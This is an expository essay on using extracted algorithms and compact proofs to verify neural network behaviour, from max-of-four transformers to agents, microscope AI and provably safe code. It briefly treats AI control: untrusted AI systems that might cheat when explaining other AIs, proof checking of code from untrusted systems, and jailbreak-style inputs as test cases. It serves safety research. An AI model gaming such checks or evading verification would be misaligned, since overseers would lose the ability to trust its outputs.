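testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that a theory should prove itself on unfamiliar inputs, and asks which texts the Goodfire studies used. The post proposes trying nonsense text, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model can learn only from its prompt. In one of the proposed tests, the model would receive observations from a randomly generated environment and have to predict the next one. Descriptions based on familiar topics would probably help little there, because the model would have to work out the environment's rules as it went along.

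## Verifying behaviour through an extracted algorithm

An extracted algorithm that has passed such checks can help researchers work out how a network will behave in untested situations. Suppose they find that a network returns the largest of four numbers. They could replace the network with a one-line program and prove properties of the program, as Bastani and colleagues did with VIPER's trees. They could keep the network and use the algorithm to shorten a proof about it. Or they could skip proofs and use the algorithm to predict where the network might fail, then test it there.

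Researchers who study agents have mostly done the last of these. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, traced the Sokoban agent's failures on large boards to fading paths and repaired them. Such predictions can fail, as they would on Leela's forgotten puzzles. A proof about an extracted program also doesn't cover the network it came from. Proving properties of the network directly would avoid both problems, but so far this has worked only for very small networks.

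### A proof that tries every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and each started from different random weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

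The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. It doesn't include the time people spend studying the network beforehand.

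The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and an input of 20 numbers would have about 10³⁶ possible values, too many for any computer to check. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but gives no information, because it holds for every network.

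### How the algorithm shortens the proof

The networks find the largest number by giving larger numbers more attention and copying what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, regardless of their order. For the input 35, 40, 37, 38, about 90% of the attention goes to the 40.

This description suggests which inputs a tester would try first when looking for errors. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, only about 53% of the attention goes to the 40. The copying step is also unreliable for numbers up to about 6, which matters only if all four numbers are that small.

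Knowing the algorithm lets a proof treat many inputs as one case. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on [5, 5, 40, 12], [9, 9, 40, 12] and a few similar inputs, it must also be right on [5, 9, 40, 12]. The proof therefore only needs to consider the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases is on the order of 64³, however long the input is.

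The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. It takes about 34 million operations, compared with 140 trillion for brute force. A companion post, also titled *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the brute-force figure as about 1 trillion, which would still make the cubic proof about 33,000 times shorter.

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

To shorten the proof further, the researchers considered only two numbers at a time, taking the worst case for each part of the network separately even when those worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their total contribution is always 0. But the worst case is 0 for the first part and −10 for the second, so a proof that treats them separately can only guarantee a total of at least −10.

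The researchers recovered some of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, the two terms would cancel. The researchers applied the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 variants of these shorter proofs to the 151 networks, for a total of 102 strategies. The table shows some of the averages.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
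|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without moving terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two numbers at a time, with the cheapest approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The networks are the same in every row, so a guarantee of 28.3% is low because of a weak proof rather than weak networks. The last three proofs take about the same number of operations only because the networks are so small. The approximations that need the least computation would save more of it if the range of numbers were larger.

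A short proof's guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the proofs replace the attention scores with a single pattern, in which attention depends only on a number's size. On average, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. In networks where it dominates even more, proofs of the same length tend to give better guarantees. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a promising way to evaluate explanations because it combines several of their criteria.

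The method is a poor way to measure average accuracy, though, because a test on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by only 0.03 percentage points. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross gave two reasons for preferring proofs. Random tests can miss rare failures, while a proof covers every input in the groups it certifies. And if AI systems are to explain other AI systems, they can't easily produce a short proof by cheating.

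Gross also pointed out that a strict guarantee about one behaviour can rule out others. If a web browser provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", attackers can't run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print documents. Evidence that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out such an attack.

### Structureless errors

The shortest proofs fail because of what the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remaining numbers, which they call structureless errors, were small and looked random.

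In the trained network, the remainders mostly cancel out. Showing this directly would require multiplying the matrices, which the short proofs avoid, so they use a bound that holds even if the remainders combine in the worst possible way. For example, if 100 remainders are each 0.01 or −0.01 with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1 in size, but in the worst case it is 1. The gap widens with each further multiplication. For the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

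An ordinary ablation wouldn't reveal this problem, because it tests only one replacement value and a proof has to allow for the most harmful value. Zeroing the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, which makes this part seem irrelevant.

Some of the apparent noise may be structure the researchers have missed. In a discussion below the companion post, a member of the team reported that the error bound was about four standard deviations worse for the real remainders than for random numbers put in their place.

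Multiplying the matrices is feasible in a small network, but larger networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Gross suggested retraining networks to suppress the remainders, or sampling the remainders and accepting a guarantee that holds only with high probability. He saw no fundamental obstacle to proofs about large networks retrained for this purpose, but he didn't expect useful short proofs about models deployed without that retraining.

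### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a compact proof to help settle a dispute over the algorithm that networks learn for combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 pairs. Two earlier studies had proposed incompatible algorithms for this task, the conflict that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite. Wu and colleagues found a structure in their networks' weights that both studies had overlooked.

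They then wrote a program that uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. The program calculates how far the right answer leads the runner-up in the idealised version, and the most that the real network can differ from that version. If this maximum difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The program ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

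*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a layer of neurons helps a network do clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2). Earlier researchers had described this layer only by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. According to Wu and colleagues, the new explanation makes it possible to calculate a bound on the network's error quickly.

For language models, researchers have begun to certify the explanations themselves. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins for parts of a model. Replacing one word with a synonym could change many of the 20 strongest features, and so change what the activations appeared to mean. The researchers then calculated how far a stand-in can differ from the model for any input near a given sentence. In GPT-2, this difference was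 substantial in every layer and grew towards the output.

Retraining one stand-in reduced the certified gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. This may be partly due to the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements. A proof that relied on such features would have to allow for this variation.

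Two other studies certify explanations for a limited range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention in transformers, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does it for circuits in image networks. None of these studies involves an agent, and there seems to be no published compact proof about one.

### What an agent adds

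An agent's actions change its situation, so a move that is safe by itself can make a later disaster unavoidable. A network that picks the largest of four numbers doesn't have this problem, because its answer has no effect on its next input.

Suppose an agent drives a cart along a track whose last safe square is number 10. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed in squares. The agent follows a rule that looks cautious. It speeds up if the cart will still be on the track after the next move, and brakes otherwise.

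| Step | Action | Speed | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Speed up | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Speed up | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Speed up | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Speed up | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | Brake | 3 | 13 |

The first four moves all pass the one-step check, but after the fourth no action can keep the cart on the track. A correct proof that the agent always follows its rule would therefore not show that the cart stays on the track.

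A better rule reserves room for braking. A cart with speed v that brakes at every step travels another v(v − 1)/2 squares before it stops. The agent should therefore make a move only if afterwards

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 10,

where x is the cart's square. If the condition holds now, it also holds after braking, because the cart uses up exactly the distance it had reserved. So a permitted move always exists, and the cart never leaves the track, no matter how long it runs.

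This proof is correct, but it assumes a transition model in which the brakes always work. If they fail for one step when the cart is on square 6 at speed 3, the cart rolls on to square 9, and even if the brakes then work, the next move takes it to square 11.

In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a safety claim about a network that controls something has to specify the possible starting states, equations for how the state changes, the disturbances to allow for, the number of steps, and the unsafe states at each step. The proofs about the largest of four numbers need none of this. They also assume that every input is equally likely, whereas an agent's actions determine which inputs it receives. Even with random inputs, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy per step would guarantee nothing over 22 steps, because the allowed 4.7% chance of error per step adds up to more than 100%.

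Sokoban's rules are short and exact, so the environment would be the easy part of a proof. The agent would be harder, because it passes its hidden state from step to step and uses nine layers of computation for each move. A proof about 50 moves would have to cover 450 layers, and structureless errors could accumulate in all of them. For a robot, the equations describing the environment are also approximations.

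### Learning from a network without deploying it

People could avoid having to prove that an agent is safe by not deploying one. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger describes an alternative imagined by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a network to predict data, study what it had learnt, and use this knowledge to decide what to do. Hubinger calls such a system a microscope AI, because people benefit from looking inside it rather than from its outputs. For example, a microscope AI would let people study the knowledge of languages behind the translations that Google Translate provides. The chess lessons that Schut and colleagues drew from AlphaZero are a modest example, although AlphaZero was trained to play and not just to predict.

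The obvious objection to microscopes is that agents are more useful, since someone who has to study a network and then act will usually be slower than a system that acts by itself. Olah largely agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete, and put more hope in using interpretability to find problems before deployment. He thought machine learning researchers might still turn away from agents. Hubinger adds that a group with a large lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for some time.

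The plan also requires that people can read what a powerful network has learnt. Olah compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could understand it and it would match the network. He conjectured, based mainly on image networks, that networks' concepts would become clearer as the networks approached human ability, then become alien to people once the networks surpassed it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists microscope AI among the field's unsolved applications.

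### Replacing networks with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose deploying what a network has learnt as ordinary code. In their view, networks are valuable because they learn well, and once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run it just as efficiently. An AI system would discover the algorithm, and people with AI assistance would specify what the finished code must and must not do. AI systems would then write the code and a proof that it meets the specification. A language model could write the code directly, or a second AI system could extract the algorithm from the weights of the system that discovered it.

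Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, computer chips would not run any powerful program without a valid proof. An untrusted system could supply both the program and its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

They also call this the only path to controllable AI. They argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. But a proof can exist and still be far too long to use, like the brute-force proof for 20 numbers. A system without a usable proof may therefore still be safe, although nobody could be certain of it.

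Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal bugs, but not that the rover would land. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless would be much harder, because it would require a model of the human body, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

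A commenter replied that this objection addresses a stronger claim than the proposal needs, because proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. That is a fair answer for dangers people can list in advance, but such a proof gives no protection against unlisted pathogens.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. One reason he gives is that developers who restricted themselves to verified software would fall behind those who build generally capable AI. The evidence on performance is mixed, since Verma and colleagues' racing program was slower than its network, but Codex's programs often beat trained networks.

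AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so extraction now looks like one of the harder steps. MIPS works only on tiny networks, and AlgZoo gives only a partial explanation of a network with 432 parameters. Before trying to prove anything, Gross would simplify a large network, learn how it works, and have an AI system write a new program that uses the same principles and is easier to verify.

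Filan doubted that this would be enough for the most important tasks. Aircraft still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, presumably because people handle some situations better than any program that engineers could verify. Gross conceded that such tasks may need systems as complicated as the ones people can't yet explain. In that case, he said, other AI systems would have to understand these systems well enough to show why they behave safely, and perhaps to prove it.
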